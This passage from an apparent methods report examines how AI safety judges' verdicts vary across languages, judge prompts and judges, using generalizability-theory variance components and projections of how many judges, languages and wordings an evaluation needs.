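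The experts can confirm that the prompts mean the same thing, but not that a judge will respond to them the same way. If one wording produces an unusually high unsafe rate, the evaluator should ask the experts to recheck it and remove it only if they find a difference in meaning. Removing it just because its rate is high would make the estimated variance too small.

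## Variance from language

When Zhou and colleagues had four AI judges score the same answers in 23 languages, the average score was 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. English was near the bottom at 3.25. These differences in average score are the main effect of language, which here includes any effect of the translations.

### How far scores shift between languages

The reward models in the study showed a strong tendency to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web pages was −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. However, all 23 languages are high- or middle-resource by the paper's classification, so the trend may not hold for lower-resource languages such as Yoruba or Wolof.

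Mehrabi and colleagues included 18 low-resource languages and found that judges did not consistently score English higher or lower than these languages. With plain English instructions, the judges scored English 0.25 points higher on question answering but 0.35 points lower on maths. This is a weaker test, because the texts often differed between languages and most were good answers with little room for a higher score.

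The cause of the shift is unclear. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores in languages where the text was harder for the underlying model to predict. But language still helped to predict scores after they controlled for predictability, and within a single language, less predictable answers did not consistently score higher.

Language explains about 0.6% to 1.3% of the variance in single scores for the four prompted judges, based on eta squared values derived from Zhou and colleagues' test statistics. But averaging over more items does not reduce the language effect.

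These scores are also only indirect evidence about safety verdicts. A quarter of the items concerned safety, but the judges were instructed to score overall quality, and their prompt did not define "unsafe".

### Language effects that judges share

A shift in scores between languages can be common to all judges or specific to one. The next table uses Zhou and colleagues' averages for the safety items. Each figure is a judge's average in one language minus that judge's average over all 23 languages.

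| Language | Aya Expanse | Qwen 2.5 | M-Prometheus | Llama 3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| Persian | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.30 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Hebrew | +0.18 | −0.14 | −0.46 | +0.18 | −0.06 |
| Arabic | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.55 | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Polish | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.19 |

All four judges scored Hindi above their own average and Polish below it. Averaging the judges therefore leaves a shift of +0.30 for Hindi, about the same as each judge's own shift. For Arabic, M-Prometheus was much stricter than usual and Llama 3.1 slightly more lenient, so their shifts partly cancel in the average.

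In the score model, the shared shift is the language main effect and the rest is the language-by-judge interaction. For a panel of *n* judges, the variance of a language's shift is

$$\sigma^2_l + \frac{\sigma^2_{lj}}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. Applying the mean-square method to the safety averages for all 23 languages gives a language component of 0.010 and a language-by-judge component of 0.028.

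| Judges in the panel | Shared variance | Judge-specific variance | Standard deviation of a language's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.20 points |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.13 points |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.11 points |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 | 0.10 points |

Even an unlimited panel of judges would only halve the typical shift. Averaging over more languages reduces the part of the shift that judges share, but only for conclusions about languages in general. A developer's estimate of the unsafe rate for Hindi would still include the full Hindi shift.

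These components are approximate. Each average covers about 100 items, so the judge-specific component includes some noise. The shared component may also include the effect of the translated instructions, which were the same for all four judges.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that judges mostly agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest. On the safety items, however, the judge-specific component is nearly three times as large as the shared component. A new judge can also change the pattern. Korean had the fourth-highest safety average among the original four judges, but was among the three lowest for the added judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

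Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether using a panel of judges makes verdicts more consistent across languages. They gave judges correct answers to five kinds of task, including translation and summarisation, in 25 languages in total. They measured each judge's consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. A majority vote of three judges was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, which is why Fu and Liu recommend it. But it was more consistent than the best of the three in only two of ten comparisons. Shared language effects would produce this result, but so could combining one consistent judge with two less consistent ones.

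Judges' accuracy also varies by language. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the judge that agreed best with human safety labels in one of four languages was not necessarily the best in another. A model's general knowledge in a language did not predict how well it judged safety in that language. Evaluators therefore can't choose a judge for Telugu based on its English results or its score on a general Telugu test.

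### One cut-off for every language

Many systems turn scores into decisions with a single cut-off. Zhou and colleagues set one at the median score for each model and type of task, then measured the share of answers above it in each language. Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares was 43.0 percentage points for difficult chat requests and 36.9 for safety items. On the safety items, the gap was 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B.

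*Pairwise accuracy*, the most common check on reward models, does not detect this problem. It is the share of cases in which a model scores the better of two answers higher. Both answers are in the same language, so any shift in scores common to that language cancels out. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA had a pairwise accuracy of 93% on English safety items and 87% on Ukrainian ones, but it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

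The size of these gaps depends partly on using the median as the cut-off, because many answers score near it. Safety cut-offs usually flag far fewer answers. If scores are normally distributed and two languages' averages are one standard deviation apart, 31% of answers in one language and 69% in the other pass a cut-off midway between the averages, a gap of 38 points. A cut-off that would flag 6% of answers in a language whose average is halfway between the two flags 2% in one and 15% in the other. That gap is only 13 points, but the higher unsafe rate is about seven times the lower one.

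### Calibrating each language

An evaluator can correct for an overall shift by subtracting it. For each language, Zhou and colleagues took the difference between its average score and the average over all languages, then subtracted that difference from every score in the language. This has the same effect as giving each language its own cut-off.

| Type of task | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
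|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Difficult chat | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

The correction reduced the gap by an average of 60.9%. The reduction would probably be smaller on new answers, because the study appears to have estimated the corrections from the same scores it used to measure the remaining gap.

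Some of the gap remained because languages differ in more than their average scores, and a single correction per language can't fix the other differences. English scores were more spread out than Persian ones, so the same cut-off selects a different share of answers even when the averages match. Some individual answers also scored unusually high or low in one language.

Calibration needs the same answers in every language. If an evaluator calibrated on a chatbot's new answers in each language, the subtraction would also remove any real difference in how safely the chatbot behaves. Each judge also needs its own correction, because one that suits M-Prometheus in Arabic would make Llama 3.1's Arabic scores worse. Human labels are still needed to determine which language's scores were right, since matching the averages does not show this.

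For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, a precise correction requires many items. In the opening example, judge A flagged 16 of 200 answers in English and 10 after translation into Hindi, a shift of 3 percentage points. Even if all 10 were among the original 16, the 95% interval for that shift would run from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. The evaluator could conclude that judge A was more lenient in Hindi but could not estimate the difference precisely.

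### Language and prompting strategy

Zhou and colleagues used one judge prompt, translated into each language. Mehrabi and colleagues used nine prompting strategies in a study of four judges and 27 languages. The table gives eta squared for each factor in that study.

| Task | Language | Judge | Strategy | Judge × strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| Translation | 0.325 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
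| Translation without SSA-MTE | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.114 |
| Summaries | 0.032 | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Question answering | 0.012 | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
| Maths | 0.010 | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |

Language accounts for 0.325 of the variance in translation scores. This share falls to 0.030, in line with the other tasks, when the analysis excludes SSA-MTE, a set of machine translations whose quality varied between languages. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might blame the judges for quality differences they had scored correctly.

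Without SSA-MTE, the interaction between judge and strategy is larger than the language effect in every task. The language of the instructions contributes to this interaction. Mehrabi and colleagues used verified translations of the instructions for four languages. The next table shows how the average score changed when these translations replaced the English instructions.

| Language | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
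|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Catalan | −0.06 | +1.82 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |

Gemma's scores rose in all four languages, and both Qwen judges' scores fell. Poor translation is unlikely to explain this difference, though Gemma's low baseline scores exaggerate its rise. Aya's shift also depended on the language, with a large drop only in Persian. A model with only two-way interactions would not capture this pattern, which involves the judge, the instructions and the content language together.

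The study is not a four-facet G study of safety, because none of its tasks concerned safety and it analysed language separately from judge and strategy. It therefore does not estimate how judge or strategy interacts with language. The data sets also covered different languages, with only Hausa and Swahili appearing in all four tasks, so a difference between two languages may come from the texts. The study reports eta squared instead of variance components.

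### Agreement on safety verdicts in six languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, crossed items, languages and judges in a study of safety judgments. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests involving violence, self-harm or crime. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges, all given the same prompt, then assessed every item in all six languages on six yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer was safe and whether it refused the request.

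For the advice items, the next table shows how often each judge gave the same safety verdict in two languages, along with Krippendorff's alpha. The last column shows the approximate share of answers that each judge called unsafe, calculated from those two figures.

| Judge | Same verdict in two languages | Alpha | Answers called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | about 61% |
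| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | about 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | about 2% |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | about 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | about 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | probably 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Command-A's verdicts differed in 1.33% of comparisons between languages. If it had called about 1% of answers unsafe at random, its verdicts would have differed in about 1.46% of comparisons, so its alpha is 1 − 1.33 / 1.46 = 0.09.

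For yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is roughly the share of a judge's variance that comes from stable differences between items. Command-A's alpha of 0.09 means that its few unsafe verdicts mostly fell on different answers in different languages. This disagreement barely affects its unsafe rate, which would still be near 1% in every language, but a company could not rely on Command-A to choose which answers to review.

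GPT-4o-mini gave every advice item the same safety verdict in every language. This is not a sign of good judgement, because a judge that never flags anything will always be consistent. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers, so it may have been lenient towards them.

The same data show whether verdicts change more with the language or with the judge. The figures below are Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results, averaged across judges and languages.

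| What changed | Advice items: safety verdict differed | Violence items: safety verdict differed |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 6% | 7% |
| Judge only | 23% | 9% |
| Phrasing of the English answer only | 7% | not tested |

For the advice items, changing the judge affected scores almost four times as much as changing the language. Most of the difference comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote that AI systems should not give such advice in regulated fields. In effect, it applied a different definition of "safe" from the other judges. The gap was much smaller for the violence items, where the judges' definitions were closer.

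Translation changed the verdict about as often as rephrasing the answer in English did. Some of the apparent language effect may therefore be general sensitivity to phrasing. The comparison is imperfect, because some rephrased answers were deliberately more enthusiastic or more cautious than the original. All these figures also include random variation between runs. The published agreement figures for French and Farsi advice are identical, probably by mistake, but leaving out either language barely changes the averages.

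More specific questions produced more consistent verdicts. On the violence items, alpha between judges was at least 0.89 in every language when they judged whether the answer refused, but 0.42 to 0.61 when they judged whether it was safe. An unclear criterion can also lead one judge to opposite verdicts in two languages. Gemini called one answer safe in English but called the Hindi version unsafe because it lacked a warning, although the English version had no warning either.

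Fu and Liu's low kappas need the same care, because a judge can have a low kappa even if it rarely changes its verdict between languages. Their abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in their results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Every answer in the study was correct, so a good judge had few real differences to detect. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers on a reading task, and its kappa of 0.14 implies the same verdict in about 96% of comparisons between languages. Llama 3.3 accepted only 53.6% of answers on a translation task, and its kappa of 0.15 implies the same verdict in about 58% of comparisons.

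### Fresh answers and human checks

Government AI institutes from several countries jointly tested the safety of two AI systems in ten languages for the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The systems wrote new answers in each language, and one AI judge and human annotators then decided whether each answer was acceptable.

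| Language | Judge and human disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

In the human ratings, each system's acceptable rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of its English rate. The judge's disagreement with people in Japanese was as large as the differences the exercise was meant to measure. The disagreement rate counts errors in both directions, so the error in the overall acceptable rate could be smaller. But the most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers, which makes a system look safer than it is.

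The differences between languages may not all come from the judge. Each institute annotated only one to three languages, so strict annotators in one country would look like a language effect. The test sets also differed. Attempts to bypass a system's safeguards caused the most disagreement in the non-English test sets that included them, but the Cantonese set had none, so its low disagreement figure may reflect easier material.

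*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* gives more encouraging evidence. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9,450 answers to harmful requests in ten languages, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75. That figure pools the languages, so agreement could be much weaker in some of them.

The main study used GPT-5.2 as its only judge and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were most unsafe in English. Across the 16 configurations of Grok, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A judge that was more lenient in Bengali would produce the same pattern. The researchers examined 300 requests and answers from such configurations and confirmed the labels. The English answers complied in detail, while the answers in lower-resource languages were short refusals, which makes judge leniency a less likely explanation.

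In Chung and Freienthal's study of customer-support conversations, scores shifted a lot between languages, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The judge's grammar scores averaged 2.22 in Estonian, 2.65 in Finnish and 2.67 in Hungarian, yet at most three of the 15 pairs of models changed places between any two of these languages. The models wrote new conversations in each language, so the lower Estonian scores may reflect worse Estonian. Chung and Freienthal also compared six judges, but only on Finnish text. The judges' scores were nearly identical there, which doesn't show whether they would also agree on Estonian or Hungarian.

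### The missing four-facet study

A search found no study that fully crossed items, languages, judge prompts and judges on safety scores, although one may exist. Multilingual work is a small part of research on AI judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned AI judges. Only 33 used them to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of those relied on a single judge.

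| Study | Items | Languages | Judge prompts | Judges | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Same answers, translated | 23 | One, translated | 4, plus 4 reward models | A quarter of the items |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Differ between data sets | 27 | 9 strategies | 4 | No |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Same answers, translated | 6 | One | 6 | Yes |
| Fu and Liu | Same correct answers | 25 in total | One in the main test | 5 | No |
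| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Fresh answers | 10 | One | 1 | Yes |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | Fresh answers | 10 | One | 3 on a subset | Yes |

Without such a study, the interactions between language and judge prompt are the least certain part of the score model for safety. Mehrabi and colleagues' results suggest these interactions could be large, at least when the instruction language changes. These studies don't show whether an ordinary rewording that makes a judge stricter in English also makes it stricter in Hindi.

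Adding more wordings to Vishnubhotla and colleagues' design would fill this gap. Five wordings would require 356 × 6 × 6 × 5 = 64,080 judge calls, not many more than the 50,760 verdicts Messing collected for about $12. Checking the translations would cost far more because speakers of five languages would have to read 1,780 translated items.

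## Projecting how many judges, languages and prompts are needed

To project the error of an untried design, the evaluator divides each variance component from the G study by the number of judges, judge prompts or languages that the design averages over, then adds up the components that count as error.

### Relative and absolute error

Suppose several judges score every answer under several judge prompts, with one or more runs of each combination, and an answer's score is the average of all these verdicts. *Relative error* affects how the answers compare with each other, so it comes only from terms that include the item (*i*):

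$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{ip}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ipj}}{n_p n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_p n_j n_r}$$

Here *n* is the number of judge prompts (*p*), judges (*j*) or runs (*r*) in the planned design, and *e* is run-to-run noise together with anything unexplained. *Absolute error* is the difference between an answer's score and its universe score. It also includes the overall strictness of the chosen wordings and judges:

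$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pj}}{n_p n_j}$$

The generalizability coefficient compares the signal with the relative error, and the dependability coefficient compares it with the absolute error:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

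Φ cannot be higher than Eρ², because absolute error includes all of the relative error. NCME interprets Eρ² as the expected correlation between two parallel sets of scores. An Eρ² of .74 means that if two teams each chose their own judges and wordings, their scores for the same answers would correlate at about .74.

A design that also averages over languages follows the same pattern. The relative error then includes the item-by-language component divided by the number of languages, and the absolute error also includes the language component.

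### Kishore's projections

Kishore calculates both coefficients for the artificial data set described earlier, in which three model judges score 120 short texts. The texts are the object of measurement. The estimated variance components, in squared scale points, are as follows.

| Source | Component | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.089 | Signal |
| Text × wording | 0.052 | Relative and absolute error |
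| Text × judge | 0.154 | Relative and absolute error |
| Text × wording × judge | 0.072 | Relative and absolute error |
| Run-to-run noise | 0.108 | Relative and absolute error |
| Wording | 0.053 | Absolute error only |
| Judge | 0.077 | Absolute error only |
| Wording × judge | 0.009 | Absolute error only |

With one wording, one judge and one run, the error components are summed without being divided. The relative error variance is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, so Eρ² is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = .74. The last three rows add 0.139, which gives an absolute error variance of 0.525 and a Φ of .67. Kishore projects other designs in the same way.

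| Wordings | Judges | Runs | Calls per text | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Four calls spread across two judges and two wordings give a more dependable score than five calls to one judge under one wording. The coefficients are artificial, but the reason for this pattern comes from the formulas and also applies to real data.

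### Why repeated runs add little

Extra runs reduce only the noise term. In Kishore's data, five runs cut it from 0.108 to 0.022, but the other 0.278 of relative error variance stays the same because every run uses the same judge and wording. Even unlimited runs would raise Eρ² to only .80 and Φ to only .72.

A verdict from a new judge reduces run-to-run noise as much as a repeated run does, and it also averages out some of the disagreement between judges. If the evaluator wants to generalize over judges and wordings, replacing a repeated run with a new judge or wording never increases the projected error and usually lowers it. In Messing's safety data, five extra runs would have reduced the projected variance of the safe rate by less than 0.1%.

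Some evaluators instead set the judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts repeatable. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found that this can make the judge more sensitive to wording. They had judges choose the better of two answers for 40 items, under 48 wordings and in both presentation orders. Lowering the temperature of one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but increased the variance due to wording nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

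Suppose a judge at temperature 1 chooses answer A 73% of the time with one prompt wording and answer B 73% of the time with another. At temperature 0 it always picks the likelier answer, so repeated calls with the same wording agree perfectly, but the two wordings lead to opposite verdicts every time.

When Feng and colleagues measured the raw spread between wordings, without subtracting the noise from having only four calls per combination, it was 0.055 at both temperatures, so this simpler analysis would have missed the change. A G study therefore needs repeated runs to separate wording from noise, even though the final design may need only one run. It should also use the temperature planned for the real evaluation, since the variance components can differ at another temperature.

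### What fixing the judges changes

With four wordings, three judges and one run, treating the judges as fixed raises Φ from .90 to .96 and, as mentioned earlier, Eρ² from .93 to .98. The higher figures hold only for these three judges.

Most of the change in Eρ² comes from the text-by-judge component. Divided by the number of judges, three, it is 0.051. Moving this amount from error to signal raises the signal from 1.089 to 1.140 and lowers the relative error variance from 0.079 to 0.028. Φ also improves because the judges' overall strictness no longer counts as error.

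The interaction between text, wording and judge remains part of the error because a different set of wordings would change it. In general, a term remains part of the error if it includes at least one random facet.

### The error of one system's unsafe rate

For a single system's unsafe rate, where no component is signal, the D study projects a standard error (SE) instead of a coefficient. With items (*i*), languages (*l*), judge prompts (*p*) and judges (*j*), its square is

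$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_l}{n_l} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{il}}{n_i n_l} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ip}}{n_i n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{lp}}{n_l n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{lj}}{n_l n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pj}}{n_p n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{rem}}{n_i n_l n_p n_j}$$

The last term is the remainder, which combines the higher-order interactions with noise. Messing uses the same kind of formula, with temperature in place of language.

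The projection divides the variance from judges' disagreement about which systems are better by the number of judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* tested this with real AI judges. The study grouped its judges at random into panels of two or three, averaged each panel's scores and re-estimated the variance from disagreement between panels. Across four sets of items, the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value.

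### An invented example with 500 items

The following example is invented because there is no four-facet study of safety scores to draw on. A developer has 500 items, translates the same answers into each language and finds an unsafe rate of 10%. The variance components are in units of 0.0001, and the judge, language and prompt effects are larger than in the earlier table for a single judge.

| Component | Size |
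|---|---|
| Item | 300 |
| Language | 9 |
| Judge prompt | 9 |
| Judge | 16 |
| Item × language | 60 |
| Item × judge prompt | 15 |
| Item × judge | 200 |
| Language × judge prompt | 2 |
| Language × judge | 8 |
| Judge prompt × judge | 6 |
| Remainder | 275 |

The variance components add up to 900 squared percentage points, or 0.09 on the proportion scale, which is the variance of a single verdict at a 10% unsafe rate (0.10 × 0.90). The judge component of 16 means judges' overall unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard deviation is 3 points each for languages and judge prompts.

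The next table gives the standard error of the rate for several designs, all with 500 items and one run of each combination.

| Languages | Judge prompts | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.2 points |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.7 points |

An ordinary confidence interval over items alone would imply a standard error of 1.3 points. The true standard error in the first design is 7.2 points. Doubling the items from 500 to 1,000 would lower it only to 7.1, while adding two judges would lower it to 5.6.

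Increasing only the number of judges, languages or prompts is not enough, because the facets left at one level still contribute all their variance. With one language and one judge prompt, even an unlimited number of judges would leave a standard error of 4.6 points. Increasing all three works much better, but the design with ten languages, five prompts and five judges needs 250 verdicts per item.

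The calculation for five languages, three judge prompts and three judges shows where the remaining error comes from.

| Component | Size | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 300 | 500 | 0.600 |
| Language | 9 | 5 | 1.800 |
| Judge prompt | 9 | 3 | 3.000 |
| Judge | 16 | 3 | 5.333 |
| Item × language | 60 | 500 × 5 | 0.024 |
| Item × judge prompt | 15 | 500 × 3 | 0.010 |
| Item × judge | 200 | 500 × 3 | 0.133 |
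| Language × judge prompt | 2 | 5 × 3 | 0.133 |
| Language × judge | 8 | 5 × 3 | 0.533 |
| Judge prompt × judge | 6 | 3 × 3 | 0.667 |
| Remainder | 275 | 500 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 0.012 |

The contributions sum to about 12.25 units, or 0.001225, which gives a standard error of 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval is 3% to 17%, compared with 7% to 13% when only item variance is counted. Judges contribute 44% of the error variance, so adding a fourth judge would help more than adding a fourth wording or a sixth language.

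In the last row, dividing the whole remainder by 22,500 assumes it contains no interaction among language, judge prompt and judge. Such an interaction would affect all items alike, so adding items would not reduce it. If it made up only 5 of the 275 units, the standard error for one language, one prompt and one judge would rise from 7.2 to 7.5 points. Mehrabi and colleagues' results for translated instructions suggest such an interaction can exist. It would matter much less with five languages, three prompts and three judges, because that design averages over 45 combinations.

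Messing's real safety data show similar diminishing returns. Increasing from one wording and one judge to three of each lowered the projected standard error by 49%. Increasing further to five wordings and eight runs, still with three judges, lowered it by only another 5%.

### Fixing languages and judges in the example

If the developer supports only the five languages tested and wants an average rate across them, language is treated as fixed. Its main effect (1.8 units) then no longer contributes to the error, which lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 3.2 points. The interactions between language and the random facets still contribute.

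If the developer also treats the three judges as fixed, the judge main effect and the language-by-judge interaction drop out too, leaving 2.1 points, mostly from the judge prompts. Fixing the prompts as well would leave 0.9 points, which is less than the usual 1.3 because each item has 45 verdicts instead of one. The 0.9 figure applies only to these exact languages, prompts and judges.

Treating the languages as fixed also makes any shift that the judges share, such as greater leniency in Hindi, part of the quantity being estimated. The standard error for a Hindi rate can therefore be small even if the judges would have flagged more of the same answers in English.

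Two versions of Messing's paper show how much this choice can matter. The earlier version left the judges' main effect out of the projection, which amounts to treating the three judges as fixed. The standard error of the safe rate was 1.4 percentage points, and doubling the items would have cut the error variance by 39%. The current version includes the main effect, which accounts for 43.8% of the variance. Together these figures imply a standard error of about 1.9 points, and doubling the items would cut the variance by only about 22%. Both versions use the same verdicts, but the case for adding items is much weaker if the conclusion has to extend to other judges.

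### Working back from a target error

The formula also gives the number of judges needed for a target standard error. The evaluator separates the terms that don't depend on the number of judges, *A*, from those that do. If *B* is the sum of the judge-dependent terms for one judge, then

$$SE^2 = A + \frac{B}{n_j} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_j = \frac{B}{SE^2 - A}$$

In the invented example, with 500 items, five languages and three judge prompts, *A* is 5.57 units and *B* is 20.04. A target of 3 points corresponds to 9 units (0.03² = 0.0009), so the developer needs at least 20.04 / (9 − 5.57) = 5.8 judges, so six.

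| Target standard error | Judges needed with 5 languages and 3 judge prompts |
|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 3 |
| 3.0 points | 6 |
| 2.5 points | 30 |
| 2.0 points | No number is enough |

The required number of judges rises steeply as the target approaches the square root of *A*, about 2.4 points. For a target below that, the developer has to add languages or judge prompts, or narrow the claim. With ten languages and ten judge prompts, for example, 12 judges would be enough to reach 2 points.

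The same method works when the target is a coefficient. In Kishore's data, an Eρ² of .90 requires a relative error variance of at most 1.089 × (.10 / .90) = 0.121. With one wording and one run per judge, *A* is 0.052 and *B* is 0.334, so the evaluator needs five judges. With only one judge, the text-by-judge component of 0.154 exceeds the limit, so adding wordings cannot raise Eρ² to .90.

### Why no number of judges suits every evaluation

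The number of judges needed depends on what the scores are for. In the invented example, with five languages and three judge prompts, six judges are needed to estimate the unsafe rate with a standard error of at most 3 points. Only four are needed to sort the 500 answers with an Eρ² of at least .80, because the judges' overall strictness doesn't affect the sorting, though their disagreements about particular answers still do.

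*Ask Which, Not How Good* provides the best evidence on how much the number needed can vary between real evaluations. Nine judges scored dozens of AI systems for quality from 0 to 5, using the same rubric throughout. The items came from three public benchmarks of chatbot requests and a fourth set that the author selected because systems differed on it. The study did not vary language, and the judges were not scoring safety.

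Because adding items does not reduce the interaction between system (*s*) and judge, the coefficient for a single judge has a ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

The study calculated this ceiling for all nine judges, and again after leaving out a deliberately weak judge, an older one and a duplicate of a judge already on the panel. It also projected how many judges would be needed to reach an Eρ² of .80 with 30 items and three runs.

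| Items | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .600 | 25 | .798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | 7 | .829 | 3 |
| Author's own set | .746 | 2 | .929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | .792 | 2 | .918 | 1 |

For MT-Bench, removing three judges from the universe cut the requirement from 25 to five. The two numbers apply to different universes, so neither is the single correct one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore recommends that evaluators who report a reliability figure also state which judges they would accept.

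The requirement of 25 judges also depends on having only 30 items. With so few items, differences in how systems handle particular requests account for most of the error that a coefficient of .80 allows, so little is left for disagreement between judges. The study's published variance components imply that about five judges from the wider universe would be enough with all 80 of MT-Bench's questions. This weakens the paper's general advice to add judges before items, at least for short benchmarks.

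The scoring method made a similar difference. On the same MT-Bench questions, the projected number of judges fell from 18 to three when the evaluation used the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers instead of the general rubric. In a smaller test, four judges each picked the better of a system's answer and a fixed alternative. The ceiling rose to .986, so one judge was enough. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so each comparison needs to be run in both orders.

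A coefficient also depends on how much the systems differ. When the study included only ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Closely matched systems can have a low coefficient even if the judges are no noisier. An evaluator comparing two systems can avoid this problem by calculating the *minimum detectable difference*:

$$MDD = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2(\delta)}$$

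Here σ²(δ) is the relative error in one system's average score, and the 2 accounts for error in both systems' scores. For one judge and one run on MT-Bench, the minimum was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that the author collected from other papers were below the minimum, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale.

The number of languages needed varies in the same way. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured how accurately four language models answered translated questions. The standard deviation between languages was 12.0 points on a 100-point accuracy scale for Aya Expanse and 5.1 points for Gemma 2. Within a language, the standard deviation from resampling the questions and repeating the answers averaged no more than 1.5 points for any model.

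The standard error of an average over languages is roughly the standard deviation across languages divided by the square root of the number of languages. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 36 languages for Aya Expanse and about 7 for Gemma 2. These figures assume that the languages are a random sample from a larger set. They also reflect real differences in the models' accuracy, since the scoring compared words with a reference answer and used no AI judge. Still, a fixed rule such as "test ten languages" would give very different precision for the two models.

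### How far to trust a projection

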